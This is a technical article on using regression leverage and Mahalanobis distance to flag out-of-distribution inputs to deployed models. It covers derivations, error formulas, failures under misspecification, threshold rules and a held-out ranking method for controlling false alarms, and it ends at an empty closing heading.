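# Leverage as an out-of-distribution signal for deployed models, and where its linear assumption fails

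## What leverage measures and why it is used on new inputs

In linear regression, leverage measures how far an input lies from the training inputs, allowing for how those inputs vary together. Statisticians in the 1970s used it to find training examples with an outsized effect on a fitted model. The same formula works for inputs outside the training data, so people who run deployed models can use it as a warning that a new input is unlike the training data.

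A trained model needs a warning sign because it returns an answer for any input in the right format. A dosing formula fitted on adults, for example, will produce a dose for an infant. Testing before release is not enough. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for real-world conditions. The obvious remedy is to compare the model's answers with actual outcomes and raise an alarm when accuracy drops.

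That remedy needs true outcomes, which tend to come late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes the usual lags. A card issuer learns of a fraudulent payment days or weeks afterwards, when the customer reports it, and a hospital may wait months or years for the outcome that a clinical model predicted. Some outcomes never arrive, as when a bank refuses a loan and does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

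*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gives an example motivated by mental-health predictions. An alarm was set to go off when a classifier's precision, the share of its positive calls that are right, fell by more than 5%. With immediate labels, the alarm went off soon after the classifier began to degrade. With labels a month late, it never went off during the test. This is almost entirely because the month took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps, but late labels also delay alarms in real monitoring.

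A check that needs only the input avoids the wait and can run before the answer goes out. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that the shifts such checks find may not hurt the model's performance. They can also miss shifts that do hurt it. The mental-health simulation also included an input-only alarm, which measured how poorly five main directions of variation in the reference data could reproduce the new inputs, and it never fired either.

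### From the design matrix to leverage

Take n training examples and write each one as a row of p numbers, the first of which is always 1, so that the model has a constant term. The resulting table X, with n rows and p columns, is the design matrix. Least squares picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors on the training outcomes y as small as possible. The solution is b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and the fitted values are

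ŷ = Xb = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

H is called the hat matrix because it turns y into ŷ ("y-hat"). *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA* (Hoaglin and Welsch, 1978) credits the name to the statistician John Tukey.

Each fitted value is therefore a weighted sum of all the training outcomes, and row i of H holds the weights for example i. The diagonal entry hᵢᵢ is the weight that an example's own outcome carries in its own fitted value. Raise yᵢ by one unit, refit, and the fitted value at that row goes up by hᵢᵢ. This number is the leverage of the training row:

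hᵢᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ.

Ding (2024) proves in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* that the leverage of every training row lies between 0 and 1 and that the average over the training set is p/n. If a row's leverage is 1, the fit passes exactly through its outcome, whatever that outcome is.

The last formula also applies to inputs outside the training data. For a new input x, written with the same leading 1, the leverage is h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. Although the formula is the same, JMP's *Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics*, part of the manual for a statistics package, rightly lists the two quantities separately. A new input has no outcome in the fit, so its leverage can't be interpreted as the weight on its own outcome. The prediction at x is still a weighted sum of the training outcomes, though, and h(x) equals the sum of the squares of those weights. (The weights are xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.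 Multiplying that row by its own transpose cancels one factor of XᵀX.) At the centre of the data, every training outcome gets the same small weight. An unusual input needs bigger weights, some positive and some negative, which is also why leverage sets the variance of a linear model's prediction.

A new input's leverage can also exceed 1. Under Ding's formulas for deleting one row at a time, a training row with leverage h would score h/(1−h) if it were removed from the data and scored as a new input. A leverage of 0.03 becomes 0.031, 0.5 becomes 1, and 0.9 becomes 9. A training row is included in the measured spread of the data, which lowers its own score, while a new input is not. Comparing a new input's score with those of the training rows therefore makes the new input look more unusual than it should. This bias is negligible when every training row has low leverage, but it can be large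 when n is not much bigger than p.

Leverage takes little computation. The matrix (XᵀX)⁻¹ has p rows and p columns, and it is computed once and reused for every later input. With 20 variables and a constant, it holds 441 numbers, and scoring an input takes a few hundred multiplications and doesn't require the training data or any outcome. The inverse exists only if no variable is an exact linear combination of the others.

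### Leverage as a distance

The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far a point lies from a mean, in units of the data's spread in each direction and with a correction for correlation. Write z for the input without its leading 1, z̄ for the training mean and S for the sample covariance matrix, which holds the variances and covariances of the variables (computed with divisor n−1). Then

D² = (z − z̄)ᵀS⁻¹(z − z̄).

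With a single variable, D is just the number of standard deviations from the mean. For a model with a constant term, leverage is the same distance on another scale:

h(x) = 1/n + D²/(n−1).

To derive this, we first subtract the training mean from every variable, in both the training data and the new input. Because the model has a constant, this replaces X by XA and x by Aᵀx for some invertible matrix A, which cancels in the formula for h. Each centred column now sums to zero, so its product with the column of ones is zero, and XᵀX splits into two blocks, n for the constant and (n−1)S for the variables. The inverse has blocks 1/n and S⁻¹/(n−1). The input is now (1, z − z̄), and multiplying out gives the identity. Ding proves it for training rows in a different way, but the block argument also holds when x is not a training row.

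Leverage and Mahalanobis distance from the training mean always rank inputs in the same order. Both use only the mean and covariance of the training inputs, so if the training data form two separate clusters, an input in the empty space halfway between them can get the lowest possible leverage, 1/n.

Leverage is useful because it accounts for correlation between inputs. Suppose there are n = 100 training rows and two input variables, adults' height and arm span, each standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.95. The average leverage of a training row is 3/100 = 0.03. Five new inputs have the following leverages.

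| Input (height, arm span) | D² | Leverage h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.01 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.3 | 0.03 |
| (3, 3) | 9.2 | 0.10 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 90 | 0.92 |
| (3, −3) | 360 | 3.65 |

A value 1.5 standard deviations from the mean is ordinary; in a normal distribution, about 13% of values lie further out. The inputs (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are therefore both ordinary on each variable separately, and they are the same straight-line distance from the mean. But the gap between height and arm span is 0 for the first and 3 for the second. In the training data, that gap has a variance of 2 − 2(0.95) = 0.1, so its standard deviation is about 0.32. A gap of 3 is roughly 9.5 standard deviations, which gives 90 when squared. A tall person with short arms is thus more unusual than a very tall person with very long arms, but a check that looks at one variable at a time would rank them the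 other way round.

### From training rows to new inputs

Hoaglin and Welsch found the same pattern in real data on ten wooden beams, with specific gravity and moisture content as the variables and strength as the outcome. Lighter beams in the sample were mostly wetter. Beam 4 was light and dry. It wasn't extreme on either variable, but it had the highest leverage, 0.604 against an average of 0.3. A scatter plot would have shown this with two variables, but they noted that with more than two, plots may miss such points and the diagonal of the hat matrix is a better guide.

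*Linear Regression Diagnostics* (Welsch and Kuh, 1977) also aimed to check a fit, and offered a set of tools for finding training points with high leverage or influence. The diagnosis used both leverage and the residual, which is the difference between a row's outcome and its fitted value. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) combined the two into one measure of how far deleting a row moves the coefficients. On Cook's measure, a row with leverage 0.9 and a residual of one standard error matters as much as a row with leverage 0.25 and a residual of more than five. Beam 4 had an unremarkable residual, yet deleting it moved each coefficient by about one standard error.

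People use leverage on new inputs because a regression can give wrong predictions without warning when an input combines values in a way the data never did. A regression course at Dalhousie University calls this danger "hidden extrapolation" and uses leverage to identify it. JMP uses leverage as its default measure of extrapolation for models that it fits by standard least squares. But a new input has no observed outcome, so there is no residual to show whether an unusual point fits the model. High leverage at deployment therefore shows only that the input is unusual, and the prediction may still be correct.

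### What can change after deployment

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training inputs, but it can still land in the middle of the training data. A deployed model may encounter three kinds of change, which an input-only score can detect to different degrees.

- **Unfamiliar inputs.** The model meets values, or combinations of values, that were rare or absent in training, while the rule connecting input to outcome stays as it was. Leverage responds to this directly, provided the change moves inputs away from the training mean relative to the training spread.
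- **New classes.** A classifier trained on three diseases meets patients with a fourth, and no answer available to it is correct. Leverage rises if the fourth disease brings unusual combinations of measurements. If its patients look like the others on every measured variable, leverage stays low.
- **A changed relation between input and outcome.** The inputs look the same as before but now lead to different outcomes. Fraudsters do this on purpose when they keep the profile of legitimate payments and change the scheme behind it.

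Leverage cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the distribution of the inputs stays the same. The formula for h(x) contains no outcomes, so the distribution of the scores stays the same too. Every other check that uses only inputs has the same limit. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions by injecting artificial changes and hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators detected the change every time the inputs shifted, whether or not the relation also changed, but missed it when only the relation changed. The perfect detection rate on artificial shifts is little evidence about subtler ones, but the miss is more general because it follows from leaving out the outcomes.

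A monitor can also raise an alarm over a harmless shift, and some methods are designed to avoid this error. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a monitor, based on disagreement between models, that is meant to raise no alarm when the inputs change but accuracy does not. Leverage can't be used to make this distinction, because it rises by the same amount whether or not the linear rule still holds for the new inputs.

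### How researchers grade a detector

A detector flags any input whose score is above a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. Two other measures are common in OOD detection research, and a small example shows how they differ.

Suppose we compute leverage for 20 ordinary inputs and 4 OOD inputs. Of the ordinary inputs, 12 score below 0.05, 7 score between 0.06 and 0.08, and one scores 0.15. The OOD inputs score 0.05, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.92. A threshold of 0.10 flags one of the 20 ordinary inputs, a false-alarm rate of 5%, and catches three of the four OOD inputs.

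FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ordinary when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. At a threshold of 0.10, the detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs and one in four OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 25%. Lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", and "positive" here means "accepted as ordinary", so a false positive is a missed OOD input rather than a false alarm.

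AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The example has 20 × 4 = 80 such pairs. The OOD inputs at 0.30 and 0.92 each score higher than all 20 ordinary inputs, the one at 0.12 scores higher than 19, and the one at 0.05 scores higher than 12. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 71 of the 80 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. A detector can thus have a respectable AUROC and still miss a quarter of the OOD inputs at the threshold in use.

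AUROC and FPR95 require inputs already labeled as OOD or not, so they are suited to laboratory evaluation. An operator who has only ordinary inputs can still estimate the false-alarm rate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) counts a failure monitor as label-free only if everything in it, including the threshold, comes from trusted data alone. Tuning the monitor to raise AUROC on known failures breaks that condition, because the labels then influence the score.

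## What high leverage says about prediction error in a linear model

In a linear model, an exact formula relates an input's leverage to the likely size of the prediction error, but only under certain assumptions about the outcomes.

Suppose each outcome is y = xᵀβ + ε, where β holds the true coefficients and ε is noise that has mean zero and the same variance σ² at every input, and is independent across examples. The same equation must hold for the new input, with the same β and σ², which Ding calls a "stable relationship" between input and outcome. The model only has to be linear in the columns of the design matrix, so an analyst can fit a parabola by adding x² as a column. The formulas below still hold, with p increased by one.

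### From leverage to error

Write a₁, …, aₙ for the weights of the training outcomes in the prediction at x, and recall that their squares add up to h(x). Example i brings its own noise into the prediction and so contributes aᵢ²σ² to the variance. The variances of independent terms add, which gives

Var(xᵀb) = σ²(a₁² + … + aₙ²) = σ²h(x).

The prediction has no systematic error, because b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(Xβ + ε) has mean β. The new outcome y₀ equals xᵀβ plus fresh noise ε₀, which is independent of the training noise. The prediction error is therefore ε₀ − (xᵀb − xᵀβ), and its two parts again have variances that add:

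Var(y₀ − xᵀb) = σ² + σ²h(x) = σ²(1 + h(x)).

For the five people in the earlier example of height and arm span, the formulas give these standard deviations, in units of σ.

| Input (height, arm span) | Leverage h | Fitted value, √h | Error on a new outcome, √(1+h) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.02 |
| (3, 3) | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.39 |
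| (3, −3) | 3.65 | 1.91 | 2.16 |

The error in predicting a single noisy outcome grows slowly with leverage. The person at (1.5, −1.5) has about 30 times the average training leverage, yet the typical error there is only 39% above σ, and leverage has to reach 3 before the typical error reaches 2σ. High leverage matters much more when estimating the average outcome of everyone with the same measurements. The fitted value is that estimate, and its uncertainty is almost ten times as large at (1.5, −1.5) as at the centre.

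The mean leverage of new inputs also measures how much estimating the coefficients adds to prediction error. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) proves that, when training and new inputs come from the same distribution, the average squared error of least squares exceeds that of the true coefficients by σ² times this mean. No other method can guarantee a smaller excess if β can take any value. The mean is at least p/(n−p+1). With 100 rows and 3 columns, this bound is 0.031, hardly more than the training average of 0.03. With 50 columns, it is 0.98, while the training average is 0.5.

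### Why far training rows look well predicted

For training rows, h has a minus sign in the residual variance instead of a plus sign. The residuals are (I − H)y, where I is the identity matrix. Because HX = X, the Xβ part of y cancels and leaves (I − H)ε, which has covariance matrix σ²(I − H). The residual of row i therefore has variance σ²(1 − hᵢᵢ).

A row far from the rest of the data pulls the fit towards its own outcome, which shrinks its residual. Ding's textbook shows that a row's residual equals 1 − hᵢᵢ times the error the model would make on that row if fitted without it.

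In the wooden beam data, beam 4 had a residual of −0.17 and a leverage of 0.604, so a model fitted without it would mispredict its strength by 0.42. Beam 6 had a residual of 0.45 and a leverage of only 0.148, and a model fitted without it would be off by 0.53. The full model fits beam 4 much more closely than beam 6, but the prediction errors are similar when each beam is left out of the fit.

Fadnavis (2026) points out in *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* that a second model trained on training residuals to predict the size of the errors learns the wrong pattern. Training residuals shrink as leverage h increases, following σ√(1−h), while errors on new inputs grow, following σ√(1+h).

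The pull also explains why training leverages stop at 1 and those of new inputs do not. Adding a new input x to the training set changes XᵀX to XᵀX + xxᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after such an addition:

(XᵀX + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ − (XᵀX)⁻¹xxᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹ / (1 + h).

Multiplying this by xᵀ on the left and x on the right gives h − h²/(1+h), which simplifies to h/(1+h). This is the inverse of the deletion formula in the previous section. The result stays below 1 however large h is.

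The person at (3, −3) has leverage 3.65 as a new input, with a typical prediction error of 2.16σ. As a training row, the same person would have leverage 0.78 and a typical residual of 0.46σ. An operator who obtains the outcome for one flagged input and refits the model reduces the variance of the fitted value there from σ²h to σ²h/(1+h), in this case from 3.65σ² to 0.78σ². Hoaglin and Welsch warn against dropping extreme rows too readily, since those rows generally carry the most information about a slope.

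### A straight line fitted to a parabola

The linearity assumption fails when an analyst fits a straight line to noiseless data from y = x². Suppose the 100 training points are evenly spaced on [−1, 1], from −0.99 to 0.99. They are symmetric about zero, so the best slope is 0 and the line is flat at 1/3, the mean of x². The squared training inputs sum to 33.3, so the leverage at x is 1/100 + x²/33.3.

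The analyst doesn't know σ, so she uses the usual estimate, dividing the sum of the squared residuals by n − p and taking the square root. This gives 0.30, which is entirely misfit, although the formula treats it as noise.

| x | Leverage h | Error by the formula, 0.30√(1+h) | Actual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
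| 2 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 8.67 |

Inside the training range, leverage is a poor guide to which predictions are worse. It is lowest at x = 0, where the error is 1/3, and twice as high at x = 0.58, where the line crosses the parabola and the error is zero. Outside the range, leverage ranks predictions correctly by error, but the error formula based on it greatly underestimates the size of the error. At x = 3, the leverage is 14 times the training average of 0.02, so an operator who used it as a flag would have stopped the prediction. The formula gives an expected error of about 0.34 at that point, but the actual error is 8.7, because the formula has no term for the gap between the true curve and the fitted line.

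Adding x² as a column makes the model's predictions exact, but it also raises the leverage at x = 3 about 31-fold, from 0.28 to 8.73. (The resemblance to the old error of 8.67 is a coincidence.) An input's leverage therefore depends on which columns the analyst chose. The higher leverage does reflect the effect of noise, because if the outcomes were noisy, the fitted parabola would typically miss a new outcome at x = 3 by 3.1σ.

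A plot of the residuals would reveal this misfit, because they form a U. *Designing Randomized Experiments to Predict Unit-Specific Treatment Effects* (2023) describes a harder case, in which the relation is linear over the training range and bends only beyond it. The residuals then show no pattern, and the estimate of σ is sound. No check on the training data can reveal that the formula will fail outside that range.

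### Misfit does not go away with more data

With 10,000 points on [−1, 1] instead of 100, the leverage at x = 3 falls to 0.0028 and the error the formula predicts falls to 0.30, but the actual error is still 8.7.

A model that can express the true relation doesn't have this problem. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) explains that, given enough data, ordinary training then finds the best model for the shifted inputs too. If the model can't express the true relation, the best fit to the training inputs and the best fit to the deployed inputs can differ. The classic remedy gives more weight to training rows that resemble the deployed inputs, but it can't help at x = 3 because there are no such rows.

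Leverage does limit the damage when the truth is close to linear everywhere. Suppose that some linear function stays within a distance δ of the true average outcome at every input. The misfit in the training outcomes enters the prediction through the weights aᵢ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the absolute values of these weights add up to at most √(n·h(x)). The systematic error at x is therefore at most

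δ(1 + √(n·h(x))).

This gives some reason to distrust high-leverage predictions even when the model is slightly wrong. As with the parabola, adding data eventually stops helping, because leverage falls roughly as 1/n and the bound depends on n·h(x), which settles at a constant.

δ is hard to know. On [−1, 1], the best straight line stays within 0.5 of x², and using δ = 0.5 at x = 3 gives a bound of 3.1, far below the actual error of 8.7. On [−1, 3], the best line is off by up to 2, and the bound becomes 12.6, which covers the error. An analyst with data only from [−1, 1] cannot tell which δ to use.

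*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) proves that least squares can magnify a small misfit even with unlimited data. In a version of the paper's construction with illustrative numbers, all deployed inputs come from a region that holds 1% of the training data. One candidate model is off by 0.05 everywhere. Another is exact outside the region and off by 0.5 inside it. Both have a mean squared training error of 0.0025, so the slightest change can make least squares select the second model, whose error after deployment is ten times that of the first.

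This is a worst case, and it involves choosing between two functions rather than fitting a line. But the cause is general, because in least squares, small gains elsewhere can outweigh a large error in a rare region. Amortila and colleagues also give a method that avoids the magnification by comparing candidates only on inputs where their predictions clearly differ. Its guarantee requires the training data to cover, at least thinly, every kind of input that occurs in deployment, so it again does not apply at x = 3.

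### What leverage misses because it uses no outcomes

Even a perfectly linear relation leaves sources of error that don't affect h(x).

Fadnavis splits the variance of the prediction error into the noise variance at the input and an estimation term, σ²h(x). Leverage reflects only the estimation term, which is usually smaller, so it doesn't measure how noise varies between inputs. If two inputs both have leverage 0.02, but the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at one and 5 at the other, their typical errors differ about fivefold. Uneven noise in the training outcomes also makes σ²h(x) inaccurate as the estimation term, because each aᵢ² then multiplies a different variance. If noise increases towards the edge of the data, leverage will track it, but only by coincidence. Fadnavis also constructs the opposite case, where noise decreases as leverage rises so that the total variance stays roughly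 constant, but considers it highly unnatural.

Leverage can miss prediction errors caused by an omitted variable. Suppose y = x + 2u plus noise, where x and u are both standardized and have a correlation of 0.95 in the 100 training rows, but u was never recorded. A regression on x alone has a slope of about 2.9, because x also stands in for u, and it predicts well while x and u stay correlated. Suppose that correlation breaks down after deployment, and an input has x = 1 and u = 0. The model predicts 2.9, while the average outcome for such inputs is 1. The input's leverage is 0.02, the same as the training average. If the model had included u, the slope on x would have been right, and the unusual combination would have had a leverage of 0.11, nearly four times the average for a model with three columns.

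A change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome can cause prediction errors at any leverage. If the coefficients change from β to β′ after deployment, the predictions are off by xᵀ(β′ − β) on average. For example, a rise of 5 in the constant term makes every prediction 5 too low, including the one at the centre of the data. *Designing Randomized Experiments to Predict Unit-Specific Treatment Effects* gives the example of a variable that records whether a place is urban, suburban, a town or rural. Its coefficient may be zero in the training population but not in the deployment population. An analyst who sees no effect in training has good reason to drop the variable, and leverage then no longer depends on it.

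### Two readings of the score

People take a high score to mean "this input is unusual" or "this prediction is uncertain", and the two statements need different support.

High leverage can show that an input is unusual without any assumption about outcomes. This requires the mean and covariance to describe the training inputs fairly well, which they don't if the inputs form separate clusters. Whether an input is unusual also depends on the chosen columns, as the jump from 0.28 to 8.73 showed. The score has to be compared with other leverages because its size depends on the number of training points. At x = 3, it is 14 times the training average with either 100 or 10,000 points, although the score itself is 100 times smaller with 10,000.

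The claim "this prediction is uncertain", meaning that its typical error is σ√(1+h), depends on every assumption at the start of this section: the relation is linear in the chosen columns, the noise is independent with constant variance, and the relation stays the same after deployment. It also requires a good estimate of σ, which has to come from outcomes.

The variance formula assumes independent errors, which is easy to overlook. If every training row appears ten times instead of once, the coefficients don't change, but XᵀX becomes ten times as large and every leverage falls to a tenth. The formula then gives a tenth of the estimation variance, though the data contain no new information. Many visits by the same patients or many readings from the same machine can have a milder version of this effect. Copying every row equally doesn't change the order of the leverage scores, so an unusual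 input still stands out.

An operator has enough reason to send an input to a person for review if it is unusual, but needs more evidence to report σ√(1+h) as the prediction's likely error or to treat an unflagged prediction as accurate.

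## Choosing the threshold for an alarm

Most of the common rules for setting a leverage threshold were designed for training rows. On ordinary new inputs, their false-alarm rate can be anything from nearly zero to nearly 100%, depending on the numbers of rows and columns in the training data.

### Rules in use

Hoaglin and Welsch suggested paying attention to any training row with leverage above 2p/n, twice the average. Their only justification was that "experience suggests" it. MathWorks recommends this threshold in a MATLAB example, and the SAS/INSIGHT manual page *Hat Matrix Diagonal* credits it to a 1980 book by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch. Other programs use three times the average. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for diagnostic measures in Fit Regression Model* gives the cutoff as 3p/n or 0.99, whichever is smaller. R's influence.measures function also uses 3p/n, according to code quoted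 in the R-help mailing-list thread *tests for measures of influence in regression*.

These programs check the rows used in the fit, but some software applies similar rules to new inputs. By default, JMP flags a new input if its leverage exceeds the largest training leverage, and users can choose 3p/n instead. The *LeverageADChecker* in scikit-fingerprints, a Python library for chemistry, gives 3(d+1)/n as the typical threshold for d features, which equals 3p/n when the model has a constant. Way2Drug's GUSAR, which predicts the properties of chemical compounds, uses a percentile of the training leverages, by default the 99th. Fadnavis also recommends the 99th percentile, but of leverages computed on held-out inputs, which makes a large difference.

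Hoaglin and Welsch offered a finer test for training inputs from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. If the model has a constant, then for any single training row

(n − p)(hᵢᵢ − 1/n) / ((p − 1)(1 − hᵢᵢ))

follows an F distribution with p − 1 and n − p degrees of freedom. Beam 4 in their data, with a leverage of 0.604, only just exceeded the 2p/n threshold of 0.6. The formula gives it an F value of 4.5, which about 6% of rows would exceed by chance. They recommended marking rows that are significant at the 10% level, so beam 4 qualifies. But a sample of ten beams would contain 0.6 such rows on average, so one is no surprise.

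### How often the rules flag ordinary inputs

Suppose the training inputs and the new input all come from one Gaussian distribution whose mean is known to be zero, so that the model needs no constant. The leverage of the new input then follows an exact law:

h(x) ~ p/(n − p + 1) × F(p, n − p + 1).

To derive it, we add the new input to the training set, which changes its leverage from h to g = h/(1+h). The input is now one of n + 1 interchangeable rows, so g has the same distribution as any training leverage. For n rows, Fadnavis gives that distribution as Beta(p/2, (n−p)/2). This is the distribution of A/(A+B), where A is a sum of p squared standard normal variables and B is an independent sum of n − p of them. With n + 1 rows, B has n − p + 1 terms. Since h = g/(1−g), h has the same distribution as A/B, and dividing each sum by its number of terms gives the F distribution. The same argument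 works for a model with a constant, starting from Hoaglin and Welsch's formula.

The mean of h is p/(n − p − 1), which is always higher than the training average of p/n. With many rows the difference disappears, and n·h approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. The table shows the share of ordinary new inputs that each rule flags in that case.

| Columns p | Flagged by 2p/n | Flagged by 3p/n |
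| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 14% | 5% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 1% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.0007% |

If one column is constant, the 3p/n rule flags fewer inputs: 2.5% for p = 2, 0.7% for p = 5 and 0.06% for p = 10. The high rates at the top of the table match a warning in TIBCO's *Hat Diagonal Regression Diagnostic* that the 2p/n rule flags too many points when p is small.

A sum of p squares has mean p and standard deviation √(2p), so the threshold of 3p is √(2p) standard deviations above the mean. The rates fall because this distance grows with p, from 2 standard deviations for two columns to 10 for fifty. With fifty uncorrelated columns, an otherwise typical input has to be about 10 standard deviations from the mean on one variable before the 3p/n rule flags it. A threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate would flag it at about 5 standard deviations.

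When rows are scarce, the rules instead flag too many ordinary inputs. With p = 100 and n = 150, training leverage averages 0.67, but the leverage of ordinary new inputs averages 2.04. The 3p/n threshold is 2, so it flags about 48% of them. Training leverages never exceed 1, so an operator who tested this rule on the training data would see no false alarms. JMP's default threshold, the largest training leverage, is worse because it can't exceed 1, and more than 99% of ordinary new inputs score above 1.

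Setting the threshold at a percentile of the training leverages causes the same problem in milder form. With p = 20 and n = 200, the 99th percentile is about 0.18, and about 5% of ordinary new inputs exceed it, five times the intended rate.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated the effect with 2,000 uncorrelated variables and 5,000 training points. Ordinary test points lay well outside the training points. By the formula above, their typical Mahalanobis distance should be about 58, compared with 45 for training points. Maciejewski et al. concluded that an OOD input was recognizable only if its distance was more than 62, or more than 50 with 20,000 training points.

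In another of their simulations, the ordinary data formed two classes and the OOD points were shifted by 8 standard deviations from the nearer class. With 2,000 variables and 1,000 training points per class, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. A method that compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours stayed above 0.8. With 10,000 training points per class, the two methods had similar AUROCs.

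More training data partly solves the problem. Even if the covariance matrix were known exactly, a shift of 8 would add only 64 to a squared distance that has a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 63 on ordinary inputs.

### When the inverse does not exist

In the simulation with 1,000 points per class, the covariance matrix had no inverse because 2,000 points around two class means vary in at most 1,998 directions. Such a matrix also has no inverse whenever two columns are identical in the training data, or when a column other than the constant never changes.

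To see what goes wrong, take perpendicular directions v₁, …, vₚ of unit length, the eigenvectors of XᵀX. Let sⱼ be the sum of the squared training inputs along vⱼ. Leverage is then a sum over directions:

h(x) = (v₁ᵀx)²/s₁ + … + (vₚᵀx)²/sₚ.

If the training data never varied along vⱼ, then sⱼ is zero and the formula divides by zero. A common workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which replaces 1/0 with 0. This lets the calculation run, but it ignores every such direction, so the most novel kind of input can score zero. If no training row is a linear combination of the others, which requires at least as many columns as rows, the pseudo-inverse also gives every training row a leverage of exactly 1, so those scores can't be used to set a meaningful threshold.

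Ridge leverage adds a positive constant λ to each sⱼ, so movement in a direction that didn't vary in training adds a positive, finite amount to the leverage. Suppose two sensors matched each other in each of 100 training rows, their readings had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model has no intercept. The table gives the leverage of four new inputs.

| Sensor readings | Pseudo-inverse | Ridge, λ = 0.01 | Ridge, λ = 1 | Ridge, λ = 100 |
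| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| (3, 3) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| (0.3, −0.3) | 0 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| (3, −3) | 0 | 1,800 | 18 | 0.18 |

The pseudo-inverse gives both disagreements between the sensors the lowest possible score. Ridge leverage flags the large disagreement at all three values of λ, but the small one looks extreme at λ = 0.01 and unremarkable at λ = 100. Adding λ is equivalent to adding an invented training row of length √λ in every direction. With 100 rows, λ = 1 treats the unvaried direction roughly as if its standard deviation had been 0.1. The training data can't show whether 0.1 is right, so choosing λ requires knowledge of the sensors.

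Fadnavis suggests choosing λ by cross-validation on the prediction task, then doubling it and checking that the inputs keep roughly the same order. If they don't, λ should be larger. This is sensible for prediction intervals but less so for an alarm, because a larger λ makes leverage rise less along directions that never varied in training. Cross-validation doesn't help with those directions either, since the held-out training rows don't vary along them. A safer approach is to check separately for a component outside the directions seen in training, and to flag the input if that component is larger than rounding error.

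Strong but imperfect correlation can make the matrix nearly singular, according to scikit-fingerprints, so that small changes in the training data cause large changes in the scores. For models other than least squares, JMP moves the covariance estimate towards a diagonal matrix, which stabilizes the inverse much as ridge leverage does.

### Ranking a new input among held-out ones

The F distribution applies only to Gaussian inputs, but an operator can control the false-alarm rate without knowing the distribution:

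1. Set aside m ordinary inputs and leave them out of the design matrix.
2. Compute their leverages with the matrix (XᵀX)⁻¹ from the training rows.
3. Compute the leverage of the new input with the same matrix.
4. Count the held-out inputs that score at least as high as the new one, and call this number k.
5. Calculate the p-value, (k+1)/(m+1), and raise an alarm if it is at most the chosen false-alarm rate α.

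For example, if 4 of 999 held-out inputs score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000 = 0.005, and the input triggers an alarm at α = 1%.

The method requires the held-out inputs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. An ordinary new input is then equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α. This bound holds for any number of columns, with or without ridge, because neither the held-out inputs nor the new one influenced the matrix.

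*Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2022) uses k/m, without the added ones. This makes little difference with many held-out inputs. With only 20, an input that scores higher than all of them gets a p-value of zero and triggers an alarm at any α, although on average one ordinary input in 21 would score that high. With the added ones, its p-value is 1/21. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so an alarm at α = 1% requires at least 99 held-out inputs.

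The guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets. With 99 held-out inputs and α = 1%, the threshold is the highest of their scores, and the actual false-alarm rate will exceed 2% in about one deployment in seven. With 999 held-out inputs, this happens in about one deployment in 200.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how many OOD inputs the alarm catches. Random scores would give the same false-alarm rate. Fadnavis found something similar when applying the ranking argument to prediction intervals. Approximating leverage with only the top quarter of the directions sometimes reduced the scores' rank correlation with exact leverage to 0.2, but the intervals still contained the outcome about 90% of the time, as intended.

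### Why the guarantee weakens in deployment

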